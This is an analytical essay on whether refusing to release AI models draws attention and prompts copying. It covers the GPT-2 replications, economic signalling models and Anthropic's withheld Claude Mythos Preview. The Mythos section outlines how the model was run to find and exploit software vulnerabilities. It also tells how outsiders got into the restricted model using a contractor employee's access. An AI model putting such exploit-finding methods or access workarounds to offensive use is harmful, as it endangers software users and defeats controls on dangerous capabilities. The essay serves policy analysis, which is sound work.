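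Salesforce's CTRL followed in September. Critics of OpenAI's caution had said that nobody could steer GPT-2 well enough to misuse it, but CTRL let users choose a style, such as that of posts on Reddit's conspiracy-theory page. Salesforce released it under a permissive licence and asked people not to use it for violence, hate or human-rights abuses, though its researchers admitted that this request had no legal force. They said that releasing the model would make their work reproducible and help other researchers combat misuse, and they doubted that scientists could police AI by agreeing among themselves to hold back. They discussed the decision with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum of companies and other groups, but did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

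### Why Google gave the computing away

Grover, Leahy's copy, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all ran on Google's cloud computers. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and lends them to researchers for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme.

Leahy had joined the programme without saying what he wanted to build. The chips he received had too little memory for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and he had "basically given up" when Google's staff wrote to ask how he was finding the service. He mentioned GPT-2 and said he would have needed a full pod, a large cluster of the chips, and they offered him one. OpenAI's refusal may have made him want to copy the model, but he would have stopped without the pod.

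He suspected that somebody at Google found the project funny. Gokaslan's explanation, which Shevlane finds more compelling, is that the copies were good advertising for Google's chips, called TPUs. Programmers write the training code for a large model to suit a particular kind of chip, and anyone who builds on that code will find it easiest to keep using the same kind. For some months in 2019, training something like GPT-2 took much less work on TPUs than on GPUs, and every published copy advertised this. NVIDIA closed the gap by publishing Megatron-LM's code. So the two companies were competing to make such models easier to train, whatever OpenAI preferred.

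The Brown students applied unsuccessfully for computing power through the Google programme's website, then found someone at their university who knew the head of the team. He was glad to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because he had seen how much attention Leahy received and did not want a story about Google handing out dangerous computing power. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 had therefore made sponsorship more embarrassing for Google without stopping it. *Wired* still covered the students' release, under the headline "OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-Created It Anyway".

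### The groups that waited for OpenAI

Announced copies give a lopsided view of how people responded, because teams that kept their models private attracted little notice. On 20 August, two days before OpenGPT-2 appeared, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken since February with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Several teams that could have done so had decided not to, and some gave OpenAI as the reason.

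Hugging Face, which then made a chatbot, trained its own GPT-2 soon after the announcement. It wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from OpenAI, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. But it published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, the size OpenAI had already released, out of respect for colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". NVIDIA also withheld Megatron-LM's weights, for fear of bad publicity. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for a paper on detecting machine-written text, published in June, but did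 not release the model.

Few of these groups seem to have believed that GPT-2 was especially dangerous. They held back out of courtesy or to avoid controversy. Their restraint is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI's refusal influenced them, because AI researchers normally publish their models and these groups would otherwise have had little reason not to.

Shevlane found that companies could hold to the schedule more easily than universities. A company reviews its researchers' papers before publication, has lawyers and press officers who worry about scandal, and can tell its staff to wait. Universities have much less control over their staff and students. OpenGPT-2 came from a university, Grover came partly from one, and Leahy was a student working on his own.

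An unknown number of groups may have built copies without telling anyone. Among the known groups, the policy reduced publication of large models even where it didn't stop people from building them.

### How long did the refusal delay access?

Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. The models' release dates fit this estimate. Grover became available to anyone with a plausible email address about three and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. Anyone could download OpenGPT-2 after just over six months, and CTRL and the largest Grover by September.

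The delay is relative to full release on the first day, and it affected only people waiting to download the model. A skilled person with $25,000 could have started training from Grover's code at the end of May. A laboratory with its own chips would not have needed that code, as the groups that OpenAI spoke to had shown.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI's staff and partners found when they monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some users had discussed misusing GPT-2, which the monitors attributed to the media coverage. This discussion had declined by the middle of May, before any of the five copies appeared, and the users involved showed little understanding of the technology. Even by November, when several full-sized models were available, the monitors had seen no working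 code for spam or phishing. They could not see what skilled criminals or states were doing, but they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

The copies contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the full model in November, but probably not by much. On 20 August, before any full-sized copy was public, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the largest model "in a few months" unless its partners or signs of misuse gave it reason to reconsider. It already knew of the private replications, which may have shaped the plan. In November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer workable because OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, which allowed motivated people to reproduce the rest, but that was equally true in February. The public copies mostly made it harder to argue that further delay would help, and the Grover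 team gave the same reason for publishing its largest model in September.

### Which copies did the refusal cause?

If OpenAI had released everything in February, nobody would have needed to rebuild GPT-2 in order to use it. But people also copy models for other reasons, and they kept copying GPT-2 after OpenAI had released it in full. In July 2020, a student described in *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI’s GPT-2 (124M version)* (2020) how he had used Google's free chips to train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, as a step towards designing a more efficient model. The $20 reproduction that Willison reported in 2024 was also of the smallest size, which anyone had been able to download for five years. OpenAI was not withholding the model at the time of either project. Wanting to learn how a model works, or to improve on it, is enough to explain a good deal of copying.

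Commercial and academic motives explain Megatron-LM and CTRL well. NVIDIA wanted to sell chips, and Salesforce's researchers were addressing a weakness that many people had noticed in GPT-2. Large language models were also a fashionable subject, so AI researchers could expect to publish work on them and advance their careers. Both companies would very likely have trained their models even if OpenAI had released GPT-2 without comment. The refusal seems to have influenced only what they did afterwards, when NVIDIA withheld its weights and Salesforce felt obliged to defend its release at length.

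Grover is harder to judge. The team's footnote and the project's April start both suggest that the argument over GPT-2 helped prompt the work. But OpenAI's warning about fake news could have had that effect even if OpenAI had released the model at the same time.

Only Leahy's copy fits the popular idea of the Streisand effect. He said the mystery attracted him, and he had hardly any reason to try to build the model except that OpenAI was withholding it. His work gave the public very little. His large model did not work well, and he never released it. The better of his two small models was for a time the largest GPT-2 that anyone could download, but only by a narrow margin, and OpenAI released a model more than twice its size in August.

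There is also a strong case that the refusal caused OpenGPT-2, though nothing suggests that Gokaslan and Cohen were drawn to the model because it was withheld. They wanted to prove that the policy could not work, a motive they would not have had without it. Of the copies that the refusal plausibly caused, only theirs publicly released a full-strength model. It came out 75 days before OpenAI released its own, but six months after OpenAI would have done so without the refusal.

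## Why would a refusal to publish tell others that a result is worth having?

Connor Leahy said that the mystery around GPT-2 attracted him. A refusal to publish can also attract people who don't care about mystery, because they reason that nobody would bother to guard something worthless. Bradshaw lists this inference alongside the appeal of a fight and the offence people take, and economists have studied when it is sound.

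### Drama, offence and inference

Bradshaw's example of a fight is Mario Costeja González's case against Google. He did not want to be known mainly for a social security debt he had settled long before. The case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the ruling set a major precedent. People could find the case interesting without caring about the debt, but those who followed it learned about the debt anyway.

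Suppression can also backfire by offending people. The Union Street Guest House had a policy against bad reviews, which so angered people who had never stayed there that they flooded it with bad reviews. Psychologists call this reactance, the urge to do something because somebody is trying to stop you.

Others can most easily infer that a work is valuable when the suppressor explains its objection. In February 2020 Apple tried to block a German book called *App Store Confidential*, saying it contained "a multitude of business secrets". The book rose to second place on Amazon's German bestseller list. Readers may also have been annoyed with Apple, and Bradshaw concedes that the three causes are hard to separate in practice. Bostrom's example in *Information Hazards* is *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to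 ban it. Bostrom calls the book rather dull. If he is right, its contents don't explain its sales, but any of the three causes might.

A developer that withholds its own model gives people less to fight against, and whether they take offence depends on what they thought they were owed. Most people don't expect a car company to publish its designs, but in 2019 many AI researchers expected other researchers to publish their models, so OpenAI's refusal annoyed them.

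The inference that a withheld result is valuable is, if anything, stronger in AI than in the cases that made the Streisand effect famous. Bradshaw thinks people draw it most readily when they already want information about the suppressor, when the suppression is highly visible, and when the suppressor explains why the information is valuable. A leading developer that publicly refuses to release a model meets the first two conditions. It usually meets the third as well, because it has to justify the refusal by describing how people could misuse the model. Academics took OpenAI's warning as a boast, but a fraudster could have learned from it how the model would be useful.

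People are less likely to infer that a withheld result is valuable when secrecy is routine. Bradshaw suggests that when an organisation hides everything, outsiders cannot easily tell which of its secrets matter, though the secrecy itself may attract them. OpenAI's refusal stood out because it broke with custom. Many developers now sell access to their models without releasing the weights, so a replicator learns almost nothing from hearing that a company has withheld them. It is still unusual for a company to refuse even to sell access.

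### Do people overrate secrets?

People seem to value information more highly when they know it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments about American foreign policy. In one, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In another, participants rated information in documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council more highly when they took it to be secret. The researchers later wrote in The New York Times that people tend to inflate the value of such information simply because it is secret.

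If replicators share this habit, some of them will chase withheld results that aren't worth the effort. But the participants were given the information they judged and did not have to work to get it. Someone might rate a document a little more highly because of a stamp on its cover, yet not be willing to spend $50,000 on computing to replicate a withheld result. The experiments support the idea that secrecy affects people's estimates of value, but leave open whether it affects how much they will spend.

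Suppression might also backfire without changing anyone's estimate of a result's value. *Media Censorship Backfire* (Guo, 2023) models a state that can either slant the news or make it harder for citizens to get. In that model, making news harder to get can backfire even if citizens' beliefs stay the same. An AI version might involve a researcher who always knew how valuable an AI model was and would have been content to download it. Because she can't, she trains her own version and publishes it.

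### The Star and the Receivers

*The Streisand effect* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2017) treats this inference as a signalling game, a mathematical model in which one player knows something and the others try to work it out from what that player does. Someone else has already released a picture of the player who knows, called the Star, and only she knows whether it is embarrassing or neutral. She can censor it to keep people from seeing it, or leave it alone. The other players, the Receivers, can tell whether she has censored the picture, and they then decide how hard to look for it. The more embarrassing they expect it to be, the harder they look.

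Censorship therefore makes the picture harder to find for a given amount of searching, but it also gives the Receivers a reason to search more. Hagenbach and Koessler show that if all players are fully rational, the Star will not censor a picture that Receivers would have been unlikely to find while they thought it was neutral.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the Receivers expect only a Star with an embarrassing picture to censor. If she leaves it alone, they assume it is neutral, hardly look, and have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If she censors it, they look hard and have a 20 per cent chance despite the censorship. A Star with an embarrassing picture therefore does better to leave it alone. But if the Receivers had a 30 per cent chance of finding a picture they assumed was neutral, perhaps because it was on a popular site, censorship would lower the chance to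 20 per cent and be worth the suspicion. Streisand was in the first situation, since hardly anyone had looked at Image 3850 before she sued.

Since a fully rational Star would never make this mistake, Hagenbach and Koessler also considered players who only partly understand what censorship reveals. They borrowed an idea from the economist Philippe Jehiel, who modelled people as grouping similar situations together and expecting the average behaviour in all of them. Such a Star may expect Receivers to look about equally hard whether she censors or not, because she overlooks the interest that censorship creates. With the same invented numbers, she might expect censorship to cut the chance of discovery from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, when in fact it raises it from 1 to 20. Hagenbach and Koessler show that she can censor even though this makes people more likely to see the picture.

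Receivers can also be naive. If they don't think much about why the Star censored something, they react less to it, so censorship becomes safer for her and more common. Secrecy is therefore most dangerous when a naive suppressor faces a shrewd audience. An AI developer's audience includes rival laboratories and perhaps intelligence agencies, whose staff think about such decisions professionally.

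Bradshaw finds the model rather contrived, and it leaves out fights and offence. We can still take a useful quantity from it, which is how likely people were to get hold of the thing if nobody had drawn their attention to it.

### Why a withheld model is not like the picture

The Star's picture is already in circulation, so it stays public if she does nothing, whereas a developer's model stays in the laboratory if the developer does nothing. The developer can also keep the model's existence secret, an option the Star lacks.

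Searching harder is also much less useful when there is no copy to find. A Receiver who suspects that a picture is embarrassing can look for another copy, and each extra hour improves his chances. If nobody outside the company has the model, he has to rebuild it or steal it, and he might have almost no chance of doing either, even if he is completely convinced of its value. The 20 per cent in the example could fall to a tiny fraction of one per cent, and a developer could then arouse a great deal of interest with little risk that anyone would obtain the model.

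The developer also describes its secret, whereas the Star keeps quiet about hers. People have to decide whether to believe the description, and the refusal itself is weak evidence that it is true. In many signalling games, observers believe a signal because a pretender would lose too much by sending it. But a company with a mediocre model gives up very little money by keeping it off the market, far less than a company with an excellent model would, and it might gain a reputation for having something extraordinary.

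Sceptical outsiders will therefore want other evidence, such as samples, test scores or reports from people who have used the model. But evidence that convinces them also helps others decide whether the work is worth copying.

### What people infer from silence

People can draw conclusions from a developer's silence as well as from its claims. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied sellers who can prove what they say but don't have to say everything. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A careful buyer would wonder what was in the charts the salesman left at the office.

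CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the argument that follows from this, which economists call unravelling. Suppose ten firms sell products with quality from 1 to 10, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every firm keeps quiet, buyers expect the average, 5.5. Firms 6 to 10 would earn more by revealing their quality, so they do. Buyers now know that the silent firms have products from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so firms 4 and 5 reveal theirs. The average among the rest is then 2, so firm 3 reveals its quality, and then firm 2 does. Only the worst firm gains nothing by revealing its quality, so buyers correctly infer from its silence that its product is the worst.

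This happens only if buyers know that the firms have the information, the firms can prove their claims cheaply, and everyone agrees about what counts as good news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces high quality but keeps quiet about low quality, because buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or has no result. The CLS Blue Sky Blog describes another exception, in which a seller may prefer to say nothing because he doesn't know which news his audience would welcome.

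An AI developer can therefore hide a strong model by saying nothing about it. Outsiders don't know what the developer has trained, and if they suspect anything, it will probably be that the developer has nothing to show. But investors and job applicants draw the same conclusion, which gives developers a commercial reason to announce models that they aren't willing to release. A company that publishes test scores and withholds the model avoids being taken for the worst firm in the market, but it also lets anyone trying to replicate the model know that those scores are achievable.

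### Flerov and the missing papers

Silence can also make people suspect that something valuable is being withheld. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had discovered in 1940 with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause, was in the armed forces by 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across some recent foreign journals by chance and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them. The Linda Hall Library adds that he could find nothing on fission from Britain, the United States or Germany in two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

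Furnace buyers take silence as bad news, while Flerov took it as a sign of something important, because the two audiences assume different motives. A salesman wants customers to think well of his furnace, so if he says nothing, there is probably nothing good to say. A government building a weapon wants its rivals to think that it isn't. Flerov could also notice the silence only because physicists had been publishing about fission and then stopped. An AI developer has both customers and rivals, and they may draw opposite conclusions from the same silence.

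Flerov's inference was right about the British and Americans but gave him little idea of how far anyone had got. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* recounts that when he went to Germany in 1945 to investigate its bomb project, he and his colleagues found that it had not advanced very far. Researchers can stop publishing before they have made much progress, so outsiders can't tell from the lack of papers how far they have got.

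Flerov's letter to Stalin is good evidence that an expert can notice a silence and interpret it correctly, but not that the silence caused the Soviet bomb. The museum's biography says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, and does not mention the missing papers. It describes an earlier letter in which Flerov sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence sources reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, credits both intelligence and pressure from scientists for the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943. Stalin would probably have learned of the Western work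 even if the journals had gone on printing fission papers.

### Knowing that it works and knowing how

According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, people had assumed before the spies reported that nobody could build a fission weapon in the foreseeable future. The reports showed that well-informed governments thought such a weapon likely enough to work that they were spending heavily on it, but did not prove that it would, since nobody had built one. The United States proved it in 1945 by exploding its first bombs.

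Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from detailed instructions such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea. He writes that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. He also describes attention hazards, in which someone points to a dangerous possibility that was already public. Because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary who learns which ones worry experts has much less searching to do.

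The value of a proof of possibility depends on who receives it. Suppose a team could gain $1 million from a model that would cost $100,000 to attempt. The team thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a model is possible, and a 30 per cent chance that it could build one if so. Its expected return is 20 per cent of 30 per cent of $1 million, or $60,000, so it doesn't try. Then another company announces that it has the model. The team now knows the model is possible, so its expected return rises to $300,000 and the attempt looks worthwhile. A less skilled team with only a 1 per cent chance of building the model would expect $10,000 and still wouldn't try. It needs a recipe, meaning enough of the method to raise its chance of success and lower its costs.

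Announcements often include both proof that a result is possible and part of the recipe. OpenAI proved that a model like GPT-2 was possible, and its paper and code supplied some of the method. The proof was probably less informative than it sounds, because GPT-2 was a larger version of an earlier model and a competent laboratory might already have guessed that this would work. An announcement changes more minds when experts had doubted that the result was possible.

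### Counting the people who end up with access

The effects of a refusal on attention and access are easier to compare with a simple formula:

People with access = those who notice × share who try × share who succeed

Of Bradshaw's causes, a fight mostly increases the number of people who notice a withheld result, while offence and the inference that the result is valuable increase the share of them who try to get it. Withholding details reduces the share who succeed. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

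| Choice | Notice | Share who try | Share who succeed | People with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10,000 | 5% | 100% | 500 |
| Refusal to release a model that is costly to copy | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 5 |
| Redaction with one easily guessed gap | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 60% | 600 |

Attention is a hundred times greater in the second and third rows than in the first, but only the redaction gives more people access than release would have. A smaller share of people try in both of those rows because most of the extra audience only reads the news. The model's cost also deters nearly everyone else, so of the million who hear about it, 100 try to rebuild it and five succeed.

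With the shares in the second row, 100 million people would have to notice the refusal before access matched full release, and a smaller proportion of a crowd that size would be engineers. The result for the redaction is much less secure. If only half of those who try could guess the missing detail, access would be 500, the same as for release, and if 40 per cent could, it would be 400. A developer considering a redaction therefore needs a good estimate of how hard the missing detail is to guess, and it probably isn't the best judge because it already knows the answer.

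Silence doesn't fit the formula neatly, because nobody notices a result that the developer never mentions. Some people may still find it on their own, so access then depends on how many were already working towards it.

The formula also assumes that everyone who succeeds keeps the copy private. Suppose that each of the five people who rebuilt the costly model has an independent 20 per cent chance of posting it online. The chance that at least one does is then about 67 per cent. If 0.5 per cent of the million people who had heard of the model then downloaded it, 5,000 people would have it. That is ten times as many as would have got it from a full release, though they would get it later. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since several groups that copied GPT-2 held their versions back because OpenAI had.

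Counting the people who have access also treats them all alike. Most of the 500 people who download a released model may be students and researchers, while the five who rebuild a withheld one must have had money and a strong reason. A developer worried about one criminal group should ask how withholding the model changes that group's chances of getting it, because the group could still be among the five.

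## What followed when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Instead, it gave the model to about fifty organisations so that they could fix their software before criminals had a comparable model. The announcement attracted reporters, bankers and regulators, as well as people who wanted to use the model, imitate it, or show that nobody needed it.

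### The leak before the announcement

The public had known about Mythos for twelve days when Anthropic announced it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft of the announcement in a data store that anyone could search. The store also held close to 3,000 other unpublished files, because the company's publishing software made files public by default. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store, and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

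In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyberattack and defence, and planned to give it to defenders first. It had therefore chosen restricted access before the leak forced it to say anything. Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. These ordinary reasons for holding back a product probably mattered alongside the danger.

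After the leak on 26 March, Anthropic could no longer keep the model's existence secret, so its decision on 7 April was how much to say about Mythos.

### What Anthropic claimed, and who got the model

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. Anthropic's main claim, made in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

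The bigger change was in the ability to write exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found one the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later named Mythos's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for not releasing it generally.

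Carlini and colleagues also explained how they had searched for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and told the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and began with the files most likely to contain mistakes. Another copy then checked the reports. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. An outsider could follow this procedure with any capable model, but could not learn from it how to build one like Mythos.

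Outsiders could check few of the claims in April. More than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities had not yet been repaired, so Anthropic withheld their details and published only hashes, codes that will let people confirm later that it had the reports. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. The best outside check came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos better than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

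Anthropic distributed the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. By late May the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

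In June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a related model to the public. This model, Fable 5, had the general abilities of a Mythos model but blocked cybersecurity tasks, while approved organisations could apply for Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both on 12 June, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. It restored Fable once it had added stronger blocks, then restored Mythos to a smaller group than before, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes. It released new pairs in the same way in September and November. The general public has therefore had most of these models' abilities since the summer, but not the cybersecurity abilities that alarmed Anthropic in April.

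### Bankers, regulators and the memory of GPT-2

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called senior bankers to Washington in April to discuss Mythos. ABC Money's *Claude Mythos* (2026) describes him summoning the heads of Goldman Sachs and Citi, which sounds like an emergency. Claw Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that he wanted the bankers to test the model on their own systems. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent if Bessent feared attacks on banks and thought Mythos could help prevent them. British regulators put the model on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which deals with disruption to the financial system.

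Anthropic had good reason to want this attention. Banks can't repair flaws they don't know about, and a security team will find it easier to get money for repairs if its chief executive has just met the Treasury Secretary. The public debate OpenAI had wanted about GPT-2 required no action from anyone, but Glasswing depended on organisations joining and then working through long lists of bugs.

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of marketing by fear, the same charge that critics had made against OpenAI over GPT-2. But in 2019 OpenAI could only warn about how people might misuse fluent text, and outsiders at first had to take the large model's quality largely on trust. Anthropic could point to repaired flaws, and its partners could report their results with the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had used Mythos to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities.

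Nobody has separated the attention that the refusal brought from the attention that the model would have received anyway. Anthropic announced the refusal together with a $100 million programme and a striking claim about hacking, either of which would have made news. It also published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, which gave reporters more to write about. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

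Some of the attention came from a distorted story. In June Senator Mark Warner recounted a general's remark that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The general was describing an authorised test, but people online shared the story as a break-in at the National Security Agency, and the journalist who had quoted Warner then had to explain the context. A count of attention would include everyone who shared the story, though hardly any of them could have used the model.

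### The group that got in on the first day

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined that person's access with a guess about where the model was located. The group proved it had access with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond one outside supplier's systems.

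The intruders seem to have wanted Mythos because it was new, not because Anthropic had withheld it as dangerous. Their forum existed to hunt for unreleased models, and Gizmodo reports that it ran automated searches for traces of them. According to The Decoder, a member also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, the group had been getting into models that nobody had described as dangerous. Its members told Bloomberg that they wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc, and that they had used Mythos to build simple websites. People drawn by its hacking ability would presumably have tried some hacking, though we have only the group's word for what it did.

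The date is harder to explain by the group's existing interest alone. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before 7 April, and its name had been public since the leak on 26 March. If the group could have got in on any day after the leak, succeeding on the day of the announcement would be quite a coincidence. Either the announcement prompted the members to try, or the supplier received the model only that day and they could not have found it there earlier.

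Even if the announcement prompted the people who gained access to look for the model, it might have helped them find it only days or weeks sooner. They search for unreleased models all the time and had a colleague inside a contractor, so they would probably have found this one before long. The announcement would then have had a minor Streisand effect compared with silence, but it led to access for only a handful of people, whereas a release could have given access to everyone.

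David Lindner, the head of security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). His explanation doesn't involve publicity. To take an invented example, if each person with access had a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with 50 people and 86 per cent with 2,000. Adding partners can therefore affect the risk of a leak more than publicity does.

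Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That doesn't follow, because the group had a member in the right job, and a state that wanted the model would need to find its own way in. But a state would have more money and patience than a few hobbyists, so he could still be right.

The intruders also gained less than they would have by stealing the weights. They could use Mythos only while it ran on someone else's computers, and Anthropic or its supplier could shut them out once it knew where they were getting in. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on 23 April that the group still had access, so shutting them out took longer than one might expect.

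### Ten thousand stars for a model with no weights

OpenMythos, a public GitHub project, gained more than 10,000 stars within weeks of the announcement, although it contained no trained weights. Without them, it could not find flaws in Firefox or do anything else that Mythos could do. Users would have had to train it themselves, and even then they could not have known whether its design resembled that of Mythos.

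OpenMythos had no working model to attract anyone, so the name of the withheld model must explain much of the interest. That makes the project good evidence that withholding Mythos made people curious. But giving a star takes little effort. If one in a hundred of those who gave a star had tried to train the model, there would have been a hundred attempts, most by people with far too little money.

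The people who copied GPT-2 had a much easier start because they could use OpenAI's paper and some of its code. Anthropic's announcement described what Mythos could do and how the company had tested it, which is not much help to anyone building a similar model from scratch.

### Two companies repeat the bug hunt

Other outsiders tried to reproduce Mythos's findings with publicly available models. They chose vulnerabilities that Anthropic had been willing to describe because the developers had already fixed them.

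Fort reported the first of these tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He works at AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the function containing a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, explained what the function was for, and asked whether it was secure. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because finding it requires noticing that two comparisons that seem to exclude each other can both be true. One of the eight models worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and one said the code was robust.

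The models had a lot of help, because somebody had already found the right few dozen lines in a whole operating system. For OpenBSD, AISLE's prompt also asked the models to consider what happens when the numbers in those comparisons wrap around, which is close to telling them the answer. Fort acknowledged that his tests were narrow and had not shown that cheap models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

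A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time. These false alarms make AISLE's first result look much less impressive, because a model that flags two-thirds of sound code would produce too many false reports to be of much use for searching a large program. The repaired function is an unusually hard test, since it closely resembles the broken one, and the same models would probably do better on ordinary code.

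Vidoc, another security company, ran a fairer test, which it reported in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. It used two of the strongest models then publicly available, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, inside a free coding tool. The testers chose the file, the model divided it into chunks, and a separate copy of the model examined each chunk. Vidoc ran each model three times on each flaw.

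| Software with the flaw | AISLE: eight cheap models, shown the function | Vidoc: Claude Opus 4.6, given the file | Vidoc: GPT-5.4, given the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 8 of 8 found it | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | 1 of 8 found all of it | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Botan (encryption) | Not tested | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video) | Not tested | Partial only | Partial only |
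| wolfSSL (encryption) | Not tested | Partial only | Partial only |

Giving the models the right file is a smaller advantage than it sounds. Anthropic had also told each copy of Mythos to focus on one file, and worked through the files starting with the most promising. Vidoc spent less than $30 on each file, and Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD averaged less than $20. A patient company could therefore do what Vidoc did on every file in a program, at a similar price per file.

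Vidoc knew where the flaw was and could recognise it when a model described it. Someone searching blind would also have hundreds of reports about other files, and would have to check them to know which were real. Vidoc did not count its false alarms. Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, also gave strong public models the files with the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. It reported that none found either flaw, and that most still failed when it named the function. That contradicts Vidoc's results for the same two flaws, so the results must depend a good deal on how the tester sets the task. All three companies sell security software, and a buyer could reasonably ask each of them for a demonstration on flaws that nobody has found yet.

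Neither Vidoc nor AISLE built a working exploit. AISLE asked models how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw, and some gave plausible plans, but it tried none of them. Mythos had worked around a size limit by spreading its attack over several messages, and none of the models AISLE tested suggested this. The tests are decent evidence that public models could find some of the flaws that made Mythos famous. They reveal little about those models' ability to build exploits, which Anthropic gave as a main reason for withholding Mythos.

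### How far ahead was Mythos?

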